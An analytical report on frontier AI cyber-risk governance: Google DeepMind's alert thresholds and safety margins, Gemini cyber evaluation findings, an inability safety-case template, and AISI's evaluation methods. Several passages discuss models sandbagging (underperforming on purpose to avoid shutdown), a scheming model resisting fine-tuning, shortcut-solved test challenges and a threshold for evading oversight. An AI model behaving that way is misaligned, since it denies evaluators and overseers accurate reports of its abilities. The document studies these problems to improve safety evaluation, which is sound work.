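A developer that waits to act until a test places a model at the threshold has probably waited too long. The testers may have missed part of what the model can do, and users will improve their tools and prompts after release. The developer also keeps training, so its next model may be well past the threshold before anyone runs the tests again. Google DeepMind therefore acts when a model reaches the lower alert threshold, and the gap between that and the capability threshold is the safety margin. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google joined in July 2025 according to The Next Web (2026), also calls for such a margin.

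### How wide the margin has to be

Growth between tests is the easiest part to calculate. Suppose a developer puts its capability threshold at hacking tasks that would take a skilled person 40 hours. If the length of task that models can do doubles every *d* months and the developer tests every *t* months, that length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) from one test to the next. Published estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks include 4.7 months and 8 months. With a test every six months, the growth is:

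2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4 at the faster rate, and 2^(6/8) ≈ 1.7 at the slower one.

A model just under the alert threshold doesn't trigger the alert, so the threshold has to be low enough that six months of growth can't take its successor past 40 hours. That puts the threshold at 40 ÷ 2.4, or about 16.5 hours, at the faster growth rate and about 24 hours at the slower one. If a developer set it at 24 hours and growth followed the faster rate, the developer could have a 58-hour model by the next test.

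This assumes the safeguards are ready on the day the results come in. If they take another three months to build, the margin has to cover nine months.

| Time the margin must cover | Growth, doubling every 4.7 months | Alert level | Growth, doubling every 8 months | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.1 times | 36 hours | 1.06 times | 38 hours |
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 26 hours | 1.3 times | 31 hours |
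| 6 months | 2.4 times | 16.5 hours | 1.7 times | 24 hours |
| 9 months | 3.8 times | 11 hours | 2.2 times | 18 hours |

The table covers only growth. If users' better tools let a released model do tasks 50% longer than it managed in testing, the 16.5-hour alert drops to 11 hours. An error in the test would lower it further.

Frequent testing makes the necessary margin much smaller. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash three weeks after 3.7 Flash, and three weeks of growth at the faster rate comes to about 11%. If a developer fully tested every release at that pace, the margin would depend much more on the time needed to build safeguards than on the gap between tests.

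Real margins are harder to calculate because developers rarely measure ability on a scale where doubling has a clear meaning. Google defines its cyber threshold by expected harm and tests for it partly by counting the challenges a model solves. When Gemini's score on the hard challenges rose from 6 of 12 to 11 of 12, nobody could tell from the score alone whether the underlying ability had grown by half or tenfold.

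Task length also doesn't measure the scale of operations. If the price of running a model halves, a gang can afford twice as many attacks even though the model can't do any longer tasks. A margin in hours helps with models that are becoming more autonomous, but a developer worried about mass extortion would need another alert, perhaps based on successful attacks per thousand dollars.

### Google's procedure

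Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google begins with what it calls early warning evaluations, tests built around the attack scenarios it worries about. It tries to give the model suitable tools and extra computing power to get closer to what users will eventually build. In a note on a different risk, AI research, Google concedes that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing them, and that its tests therefore have to be conservative.

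Staff then compare the results with the alert threshold, which should warn them when a model may reach the capability threshold before the next full assessment. In version 2.0 of the framework, Google defined a specific alert threshold for a set of tests. In version 3.1, Google can also base the alert on expert opinion and other information. This makes it easier to catch a danger the tests miss, but harder for an outsider to know when a model has triggered the alert.

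When a model reaches the alert, Google assesses how close it is to the capability threshold, bringing in outside experts "as needed", and writes a response plan. Most plans centre on protecting the model from theft and on safeguards against misuse, such as safety training and monitoring. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, write that the company also applies protections before a model reaches that threshold, as part of ordinary development.

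Google DeepMind keeps a second margin around the capability threshold to allow for errors in its tests and in its understanding of how attacks happen. If the evidence can't exclude that a model has reached the threshold, the company labels the model "cannot rule out" and protects it accordingly. A developer needs both the alert, which gives it time to act, and the label, which accounts for uncertainty about whether the model has reached the threshold.

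Google gives later versions of a model a lighter check, and repeats the full assessment only if a new version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. It compares each new version with the last one that was fully assessed, so the gains from a series of small updates should add up until they trigger another full assessment.

The "tracked" levels that Google added in version 3.1 differ from alert thresholds. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, explains that an alert threshold indicates that a model may be approaching a capability threshold, while a tracked level is a threshold in its own right, with its own assessment and protections. Google set one tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for a model's ability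 to evade oversight. It has not yet set one for cyber, so the alert is the only formal step below the cyber threshold.

### Gemini above the alert

Gemini models have been setting off the cyber alert since 2025.

| Model | Evidence on cyber ability | Google's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think, 2025 | 6 of 12 hard challenges | Alert reached, capability threshold not reached |
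| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 full attacks | Same |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Stronger than Gemini 3 Pro | Same |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | No score in the model card | Same |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | No material gain over 3.7 Flash | "Unlikely" to reach the capability threshold |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | "Significant step up" on earlier Geminis | "Cannot rule out" that it is approaching the capability threshold |

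Gemini 3 Pro is the case with the most published detail. Google's experts counted as solved the two challenges it had completed by shortcuts, because the transcripts suggested that it could probably have solved them properly. Outside testers found it faster than people at some well-defined jobs, such as basic reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled code), but weaker on hard tasks. The model failed all 13 full attacks, which kept it below the capability threshold, but Google DeepMind described this result as preliminary.

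The result is decent evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not reliably run a difficult attack alone, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of uplift. A model that could complete one in ten attacks of this kind would still fail all 13 about a quarter of the time, and a one-in-ten success rate is enough for a gang that can try thousands of targets. The scoring also gives no credit for partial attacks. A model that finished four of five stages would score zero, even though an expert who took over at the fifth might save weeks. Google's own method treats partial automation as a way of cutting attackers' costs, so the number of stages completed, or the hours an expert saved, would have been a closer measure of what the threshold covers.

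Later findings came with less evidence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) covers cyber in two sentences and leaves the details to a separate report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) applies the same finding to the next model, on the grounds that the new model had no meaningful new abilities in the areas the framework covers.

On the same day, Google launched a cybersecurity variant of that model. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* describes how one of the company's security teams used the variant to find a critical vulnerability in under two hours, where such research usually takes months. This is a company's anecdote about its own product, and finding a vulnerability is only part of an attack, but the variant cut experts' time at that stage by far more than a factor of ten. The finding for the general model doesn't establish whether the variant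 was below the threshold. Google gave the variant only to governments and trusted testers, and its framework allows such a small release without a full assessment if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable.

Google's earlier reports said flatly that the cyber capability threshold was "not reached." In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's summary for that model, which says Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the threshold. The wording is awkward because every Gemini over the alert was, in a sense, approaching the threshold, and the formal label applies to models that may already be *at* it. The blogger takes the summary to mean that Argon may have crossed important thresholds, but Google's literal claim is weaker.

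Google's release plan is consistent with the more worrying interpretation. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google first gave vetted defenders access to Argon, including a version without cyber guardrails, and strengthened the model's safeguards before the wider release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on how well those safeguards cover cyber misuse and resist jailbreaks.

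Gemini 4 Carbon followed about two weeks after Argon's wide release. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Carbon scored 71% on CWE-bench, a test of fixing vulnerabilities, compared with Argon's 68%, but includes no finding on the capability threshold. At the faster doubling rate, two weeks of growth is about 7%. A sensible margin would cover that if Argon had been comfortably below the threshold, but if Argon was already near it, 7% could be enough to cross it.

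### Whether Google should be able to raise the alert

Google can respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold, but only if the model's risks remain acceptable and its abilities remain "distant" from the capability threshold. The stated purpose is to keep the safety buffer appropriate. Google may also adjust the alert, or test more often, if progress is so fast that the buffer has become too small.

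An alert stops being informative if every new model sets it off. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both reached the first alert, although Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly twice as many hard challenges. If that alert was set too low, leaving it there would force staff to investigate every release, and they might start treating the investigation as a formality.

The developer with a 40-hour capability threshold tests every six months and has an alert at 16.5 hours. If a new model manages 18 hours, the developer can't justify raising the alert by calling the model "distant" from the threshold. At the growth rate the developer assumed, the successor could manage 44 hours by the next test, so raising the alert would remove the warning. To justify a higher alert, the developer first has to test more often, or produce evidence that growth has slowed or that the danger begins above 40 hours. Testing every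 three months, for example, would allow an alert at about 26 hours.

Google's reports include a case, outside cyber, in which a later model did not reach an alert that an earlier one had reached. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the capability threshold too. Google then revised its framework, and under the new version Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert, even though it did better than Deep Think on some biology tests. Google DeepMind explained that the revised framework was better calibrated to real-world harm, which may well be right, and it kept the protections in place. By August 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached that alert again. A reader who saw only the Gemini 3 Pro result could easily conclude that the model was less dangerous, when the measure had changed.

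For cyber, Gemini 3 Pro still met the alert threshold after the same revision, and Google used the 13 full attacks to judge how close the model was to the capability threshold. Google had commissioned those attacks in advance, which is more reassuring than if it had sought a harder test after seeing a bad score.

Even so, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it is distant from the threshold. Frontier Risk criticises version 3.1 for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability, and notes that Google doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree. Google could address much of this criticism by setting any new alert level before it tests the next model, and by publishing the old level, the new one and the growth rate it assumed. Outsiders could then check the margin. Google should not raise the cyber alert level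 for Argon, because it can hardly call a model distant from a threshold the model may be approaching.

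## Building the argument that a model is not capable enough

A safety margin sets how far below the threshold a model's score should be, but the developer still has to explain why the score is evidence about real attacks. In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) published a safety case template for that explanation, which also ranks attackers in seven tiers. They wrote it for a hypothetical model, so a developer has to supply its own tests, pass marks and results. The AI Security Institute regards the template as a written-out version of the argument people already make when they cite capability tests to show that a model is safe. Writing the argument out lets critics point to the step they disagree with.

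### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Goemans and colleagues use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "this model is bad at finding vulnerabilities". Evidence is whatever directly supports a claim, such as a test report. An argument is the step that connects a claim to the claims below it.

Most arguments in the template use decomposition or substitution. Decomposition splits a broad claim into parts, so that "no cyber risk" becomes a list of specific attacks the model can't help with. Substitution replaces a claim that can't be checked directly with a similar one that can. For example, "this model is bad at finding vulnerabilities" becomes "this model failed a set of vulnerability-finding tasks". Each step depends on an assumption, such as that the list of attacks is complete or that the tasks resemble the real work, and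 the developer writes out this assumption as a side-claim.

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. Goemans and colleagues list eight defeaters and suggest answers to some, but leave it to the developer to respond to them fully.

| Level | What the developer claims | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model is acceptably safe overall | Outside the template |
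| 1 | It poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The levels below; separate cases cover other dangers |
| 2 | This holds for both conventional and novel attacks | Tests for conventional attacks, monitoring for novel ones |
| 3 | The model doesn't lift a given attacker to a higher tier | A set of risk models |
| 4 | It can't do tasks that stand in for the attack | Two suites of CTF tasks |
| 5 | The tasks and pass marks are good stand-ins | Experiments with people, expert opinion |
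| 6 | The model stays below the pass marks in every relevant kind of test | Several test set-ups |
| 7 | The scores are correct, and nobody could have drawn much more out of the model | Results, independent reviews, a report on elicitation |

### From "no unacceptable risk" to one attacker

The top cyber claim is that deploying the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Someone outside the safety case decides what is acceptable, after weighing the model's benefits. A full case would have further branches for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. It would also have to show that several risks, each acceptable alone, don't add up to an unacceptable one. Cyber risks can add up in the same way. Goemans and colleagues, in an example, presume that their sum is acceptable, but a developer worried about thousands of small extortion cases couldn't presume that.

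At level 2, the developer divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. It can list the conventional attacks and test for them, but it relies on monitoring after release for the novel ones, because nobody has thought of them yet.

Goemans and colleagues treat it as logically true that the two groups cover everything, because they are opposites, but their definitions leave a gap. A conventional attack uses techniques that are well understood and "currently observed", while a novel one uses currently unknown methods. A technique that researchers have demonstrated in a laboratory but no criminal has used yet belongs to neither group. Defining "novel" as everything that isn't conventional would close the gap.

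At level 3, the developer breaks conventional attacks into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, tries to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, like a power or water company. The developer claims that the model can't make the analyst as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier up.

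The defeater here is that governments may know of attack methods they don't disclose, so a developer's list of risk models could miss some. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity agencies, which might at least warn a developer that its list is incomplete.

### From one attacker to a test score

The developer cannot let a data analyst attack a real power company as a test, so it uses proxy tasks, here one suite of CTF tasks for discovering vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them. The discovery tasks range from finding a known flaw, given a short description, to finding complex flaws that existing tools miss.

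The developer also needs pass marks, which should be based on human performance. Ideally, evaluators would give the tasks to technical non-experts and apprentices who have only internet search, and score each group. Goemans and colleagues give no scores, so the ones below are invented.

| Who attempts the tasks | Discovery tasks solved (of 40) | Exploitation tasks solved (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert with internet search | 6 | 2 |
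| Cybersecurity apprentice with internet search | 16 | 9 |
| Model with simple prompts | 9 | 4 |
| Model with better tools, prompts and fine-tuning | 12 | 5 |

Even in its best setup, the model scores below the apprentice on both suites. The developer would report this result at level 7, then reason back up through the levels. Because the model fails the proxy tasks, it can't raise the analyst to the apprentice's level, so this risk model is no cause for concern.

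But the claim is about the analyst using the model, and the table shows them working separately. The pair might solve only 12 discovery tasks if the analyst's 6 are all among the model's 12, or 18 if there is no overlap, which would beat the apprentice. They could also solve tasks together that neither can finish alone. Goemans and colleagues include a defeater for this kind of interaction, which may not show up in total scores. Another of their defeaters is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly on.

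This is why the test set-up matters at level 6. In a fully automated test, the model works alone and a computer grades it. In an automated test with human oversight, an evaluator can give the model hints or adjust its tools. In a human uplift study, some people attempt the tasks with the model and others without it. Only the uplift study directly measures what the analyst gains, but its volunteers may be less determined than real criminals. If they only chat with the model, the study can also miss a danger that automated tests catch, because a technically skilled attacker could build the model into an agent that does better than the attacker would by chatting with it.

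Goemans and colleagues concede that an inability case is less credible without reliable data from such studies. The pass marks also depend on that data, so if a developer guesses what an apprentice can do, the most important number in the table is a guess.

### Two reasons a score may be too low

A model can score below its true ability because the testers didn't try hard enough, which Goemans and colleagues call "prosaic underelicitation". In the invented example, a developer that stopped at simple prompts would have reported nine discovery tasks solved and missed three more that the model could solve. The effort needed depends on the attacker. A disgruntled clerk will type ordinary requests, so modest elicitation may be enough, but a state team will build tools and train the model further. For the most capable attackers, testers should keep improving prompts, tools and training until further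 effort brings little gain and the model no longer fails for accidental reasons.

Even then, evaluators can't see every improvement that users make, and a state may have a private collection of vulnerabilities to train the model on. A conservative threshold, one with a safety margin, addresses both defeaters.

A model might also underperform on purpose, for instance to avoid being shut down. Researchers call this sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered the models of that time very unlikely to be capable of it. Their main safeguard is supervised fine-tuning, in which evaluators train the model on examples of solved tasks. They argue that a model could resist this training only after a sudden jump in ability, and that steady progress across a family of models is some evidence against such a jump. Even if the model doesn't resist, the training can fail because the examples don't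 suit its way of solving tasks, or because it learns them without getting better at new tasks.

The developer then has to assume that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only important ways to underestimate the model, and that tasks and pass marks are the only parts of a proxy test that need checking. Goemans and colleagues offer no evidence for either assumption. They admit that completeness may be the core challenge for safety cases of this kind, because a general-purpose model can be used in so many ways.

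### Does failing the easiest attack rule out the harder ones?

Seven tiers of attacker, five methods and two kinds of target would give a developer 70 risk models to test. Goemans and colleagues propose testing at least the "easiest" ones, which require the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that if an AI model can't help with those, it is unlikely to be a serious concern in the others. The AI Security Institute makes the same inference.

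A model's failure on easy hacking tasks is good evidence that it would fail harder ones if each level of hacking ability depends on the one below. A model that can't exploit a simple flaw when given a full description probably can't exploit a subtle one with no description. But a risk model concerns how much an AI model helps a person, and that help doesn't have to shrink as the person gets more skilled. A spreadsheet, for example, saves an accountant hours but is little use to someone who doesn't know which calculation to do.

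The invented model that cut an expert's intrusion from 30 days to 6 but left novices stuck would pass the easiest test, because the data analyst gains nothing. It would probably pass the harder tests too, because a faster expert doesn't move up a tier. So testing more risk models wouldn't solve the problem unless the developer also changed what it counted as uplift.

There is also no single easiest risk model across different methods. An AI model that can't exploit software may still write excellent phishing emails, so a developer needs at least one easy risk model for each method. The worked example isn't obviously the easiest case either, because someone with no technical skill who sends phishing emails to an ordinary company needs less ability than a data analyst who attacks a power company.

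The tests with human oversight partly remedy this, because the evaluator can vary the amount of help to find the least that the model needs to succeed. Suppose the invented model solves 12 discovery tasks alone but 27 when an expert gives it up to three hints on each. The score of 12 supports the claim about novices, who couldn't supply those hints, while the score of 27 is a warning about experts, who could. Publishing both scores would reveal much of what the shortcut hides, but the developer would still need a separate measure of scale, such as the cost per successful attack.

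The shortcut is therefore reasonable if the model fails even with an expert's hints. If the model succeeds only with those hints, the developer has to test experts. The template does not cover scale or autonomous attacks in either case.

### Can monitoring cover novel attacks?

For novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence that the developer monitors both the model's use and the wider threat landscape, will revise the safety case if something new appears, and can take the model offline in an emergency. They also name two defeaters: harm could come faster than the developer can respond, and the developer has strong commercial reasons not to shut down the model.

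Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, expanded this branch into a more detailed argument to study. In their illustration, the developer detects any novel attack within one day, revises the safety case within five more and takes the model offline within another, for a total of seven days. The argument also includes evidence that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, and the inference that an attack using AI wouldn't either. These details are hypothetical, and the researchers don't claim that the argument is strong.

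Relying on a seven-day response has several weaknesses. Attackers work hard to stay hidden, and they exploit some vulnerabilities for long periods before anyone detects them. NotPetya was spreading through Maersk's global network within minutes, so a seven-day response would have come after the damage. Taking a model offline also doesn't stop malware that attackers have already made with it.

The developer relies on monitoring because it can't foresee novel attacks. If the monitoring might miss some of them, the developer has to estimate the harm from attacks it can't foresee in order to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, so that the case depends less on predicting each attack.

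Monitoring is much weaker for a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer doesn't see what those users ask for. It may still learn of a novel attack from security companies or government agencies, but it can't recall the copies. Goemans and colleagues recognise this and say that an open release may need more foresight and more comprehensive risk modelling. The developer also has no emergency shutdown, and a revised safety case can affect only its next release.

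A developer could reduce the problem by first offering the model through its own servers and watching for novel attacks before publishing the weights. This might reveal attacks that people discover early, but not what they could do after removing the model's safeguards or training it further. For open weights, the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" has to rest mostly on the model being so weak at release that it would still pose no such risk after years of improvement by others. Monitoring after release can show that the claim was wrong, but it can do little to limit the harm.

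### How confident a developer can be

In the template, a claim with enough evidence counts as simply true. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that real developers would be more confident in some claims than others, and suggest attaching probabilities to them. Barrett and colleagues tried this with Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method. The developer first builds a logically sound argument, then searches for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and then decides whether it can accept the remaining doubts. The developer calculates probabilities only for an argument that has passed the check for soundness.

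The seven-day claim depends on seven judgements. For detection, revision and shutdown, the developer has to judge how well the evidence supports the claim and whether a side-claim holds, for example that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. It must also judge whether the three stages follow one another without delay. Barrett and colleagues gave these judgements illustrative probabilities. If they are independent, confidence in the seven-day claim is their product:

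(0.6 × 0.8) × (0.9 × 0.9) × (0.8 × 0.7) × 0.8 ≈ 0.17, or 17%.

A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. Here the doubts add up to 1.5, so the result is below zero and the developer can't claim any confidence.

To reach 95% confidence in this fragment, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven judgements. A whole safety case is much longer. If it had 50 judgements, the developer would need about 99.9% confidence in each to reach the same overall level. With 95% confidence in each, overall confidence would be about 8%.

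These figures probably make the argument look worse than it is. The same team may run the monitoring and the shutdown, so if it does one well, it will probably do the other well too. Every additional claim that is in any doubt also lowers the score, so a developer could raise its score by leaving claims out. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual corrections for this, but the result then depends on the judgement of whoever makes them.

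Separate lines of evidence for the same claim would strengthen the argument. If two lines are independent and each is 90% likely to be right, there is only a 1% chance that both are wrong. A developer could try to get independent evidence by running both CTF tests and an uplift study. But if it failed to draw out the model's full capabilities in both, the two results would be unreliable for the same reason.

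Even 95% confidence in the safety case would be low for a catastrophic risk. In an earlier sketch of an inability case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk, for illustration, as a yearly chance of at least one in 10 million that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. If there is a 5% chance that the safety case is wrong, the developer stays below that limit only if the yearly chance of such an event is under one in 500,000 even when the case is wrong. An inability argument gives no support for that figure, because it has no second line of defence.

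The probabilities are hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they used a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's users. The researchers then used the panel to estimate how likely each of the eight defeaters was to hold. The estimates for seven were between 62% and 73%, including those for the concerns that evaluators choose convenient tasks and that developers avoid shutdowns. The estimate for the eighth, a scheming model that resists fine-tuning, was 19%.

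Ten repetitions gave similar answers, which shows that the panel is consistent but not that it is accurate, since 50 copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. Doing well on public forecasting questions is also weak evidence that the panel can judge what goes on inside an AI company. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from AI. They also cite a set of 19 interviews with practitioners, in which 13 people had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

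The numbers are more useful for comparisons, and Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend using them this way. In the illustration, resolving the doubt about detection raises confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving the doubt about shutdown raises it only to 20%. A team with time to investigate only one doubt would have a reason to choose detection.

The search for defeaters may matter more than the arithmetic. A developer wants its model to pass, so Barrett and colleagues propose that it appoint challengers, inside and outside the company, to try to refute the argument. They compare this to a trial, where the prosecution corrects for the defence's bias. Their checklist includes whether "uplift" has the same meaning throughout the case. The cyber template has a closely related weakness, because its top claim sounds much broader than its definition of uplift.

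### When the argument should begin and when it expires

An inability case also goes out of date. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in prompts and tools, and for substantial further training. Once the model's users exceed those allowances, the developer has to prepare a new case. Goemans and colleagues put more emphasis on changes outside the model, such as a new kind of attack. A developer needs both triggers, because a model can become more capable than its safety case allows for even if attackers' methods stay the same.

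*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper by safety researchers at the University of York, objects that work on the safety case starts too late. In the template, the developer has a finished model and argues that it is safe to release because tests found no dangerous abilities. Aerospace engineers argue that an aircraft is safe by pointing to design decisions made throughout its development, not just to tests in which it didn't crash. The York researchers want AI developers to assess risks in the same way from before training until they withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues had limited their template to release decisions but expected later safety cases to cover training too.

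The York paper also faults the claim about novel attacks. Goemans and colleagues support it directly with the monitoring, revision and emergency plans, without stating why those plans imply an absence of risk. When Barrett and colleagues wrote out some of the missing steps, they had to specify how quickly each plan would work and how much damage could happen in the meantime, and the resulting argument looked much less convincing than the original three plans.

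AI researchers justify safety cases partly by their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The broadest criticism, from the York researchers, is that this record is no reason to trust an AI safety case that leaves out the methods those industries use. This is a fair objection to the justification, but it doesn't show that the template's reasoning is wrong. The York paper's alternative is also untested for cyber, because its worked example covers weapons of mass destruction and deceptive models. One of its suggestions, changing a model's training to limit dangerous knowledge, would be awkward to apply to hacking, since defenders need many of the same skills.

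Starting an inability case before training would still have a practical benefit, because the developer could choose its attackers, tasks and pass marks before it knows any scores. This would make it harder to pick tasks that the model happens to fail.

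## Testing offensive capability and reading the results

A developer that chooses its tasks and pass marks in advance still needs tests that would detect a dangerous model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped write the inability template, has run such tests since 2023. Its testers began by questioning models in a chat window, then moved to CTF tasks and later to simulated attacks. AISI describes these changes as an effort to keep pace with the models.

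### From written questions to trials with people

Tests of hacking ability differ mainly in how closely they resemble a real attack. The table starts with the least realistic.

| Test | What failure suggests | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | The model lacks basic knowledge | It knows the facts but may not be able to use them |
| CTF tasks | It lacks a particular skill | It has that skill when someone has prepared the target |
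| Flaws in real software | It can't find or exploit flaws there with the tools it had | It can find flaws that nobody planted |
| Cyber range | It can't link the stages of that attack within its budget | It can complete a whole attack on a network like that one |
| Controlled trial with people | It doesn't help those people with that task | It helps them by a measured amount |

Written questions provide the weakest evidence, and they would not have revealed Gemini 2.0 Flash's mistyped commands. CTF tasks test whether a model can act on what it knows. AISI has a suite of 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of the apprentice-level tasks, and two years later the best completed about half, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By the end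 of April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was completing 71.4% of the hardest tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, Digital Today reported.

Skill at short tasks doesn't guarantee skill at long ones. In a contest that the training company Hack The Box ran in April 2025, AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as well as the 403 human teams. The humans did far better than the AI teams on the final, multi-step challenges, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). AISI found a similar gap in an open-weight model, which matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges.

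The testing firm Irregular avoids the hints built into capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks by testing models on real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39% respectively. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

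These figures cast doubt on the inability template's assumption that a model that fails the easiest attacks will also fail harder ones. Sol did no worse on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. The differences could be due to chance, or the difficulty labels could reflect what people, rather than models, find hard. But a tester who saw only the 14% would probably have guessed a rate near zero for the hard set.

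### The missing trials of human uplift

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial, in which participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the model. Many studies called "uplift studies" may not be randomised controlled trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the phrase doesn't specify the design, the quantity estimated or the direction of the effect.

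AISI has published this kind of comparison for biology. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), their odds would be 0.25. The odds with a model would then be about 1.18, which is a 54% success rate.

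A search found no controlled trials of cyber uplift from 2025 or 2026, though developers and governments may have run some without publishing them. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on CTF tasks and tried to approach the standard of a national competition. With a single participant and no comparison group, the study can't show how much the AI added. Thresholds that name a low-skilled attacker, such as Microsoft's, therefore lack the most direct evidence. Testers have to look at what the model does on its own and infer how much it would help a person.

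### How budget and tools change a score

A model reads and writes text in small units called tokens. Its commands, their output and its reasoning all use tokens. Testers usually cap the total to limit costs and keep results comparable. If a model reaches the cap before finishing an attack, the tester records a failure.

The token cap hardly mattered for older models, which usually got stuck long before they reached it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports joint work with Irregular that found this changed around November 2025. Recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With the larger cap, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which most criminals could afford.

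In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds a little over 5 points. At that rate, gaining another 5 points would take a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt.

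Attackers won't always want the larger token budget. At 5% success and 2 million tokens per attempt, each success takes 40 million tokens on average. At 30% and 50 million, it takes up to 167 million. A gang that can choose among thousands of similar targets would do better with short runs, while a state team that wants one particular target would use long ones. A developer that reports only its highest score will tend to miss the danger from the gang, and one that tests only with a small budget will miss the danger from the state team.

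Test results also depend on the scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory and access to other programs. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, which raised the model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed, so a user with that scaffold could get the same result for roughly an eighth of the price.

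More effort won't necessarily help if a model is underperforming on purpose. As of December 2025, AISI had seen models do this only when instructed to. Its detection methods worked less well on a larger model doing a complex task than on small models, so the lack of known uninstructed cases is only moderately reassuring.

### AISI's doubling times

AISI summarises the results of its short tasks as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. It measures length by how long a human expert would need. With 2.5 million tokens per task, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time.

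In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. It was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a one-time jump.

Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The human times are less reliable because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Still, an independent study by Lyptus Research with ten professional security experts found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

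The token cap makes a bigger difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the time horizon of the best models at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger cap also makes the past year's trend about 60% steeper, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens.

If the 4.7-month doubling time shortened by the same proportion, it would be about 2.9 months. A developer with a 40-hour capability threshold and a test every six months would need an alert at about 10 hours instead of 16.5. These figures are rough because AISI fitted the two trends to different sets of models, but a developer that bases its safety margin on low-budget tests is probably making it too narrow.

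### The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy

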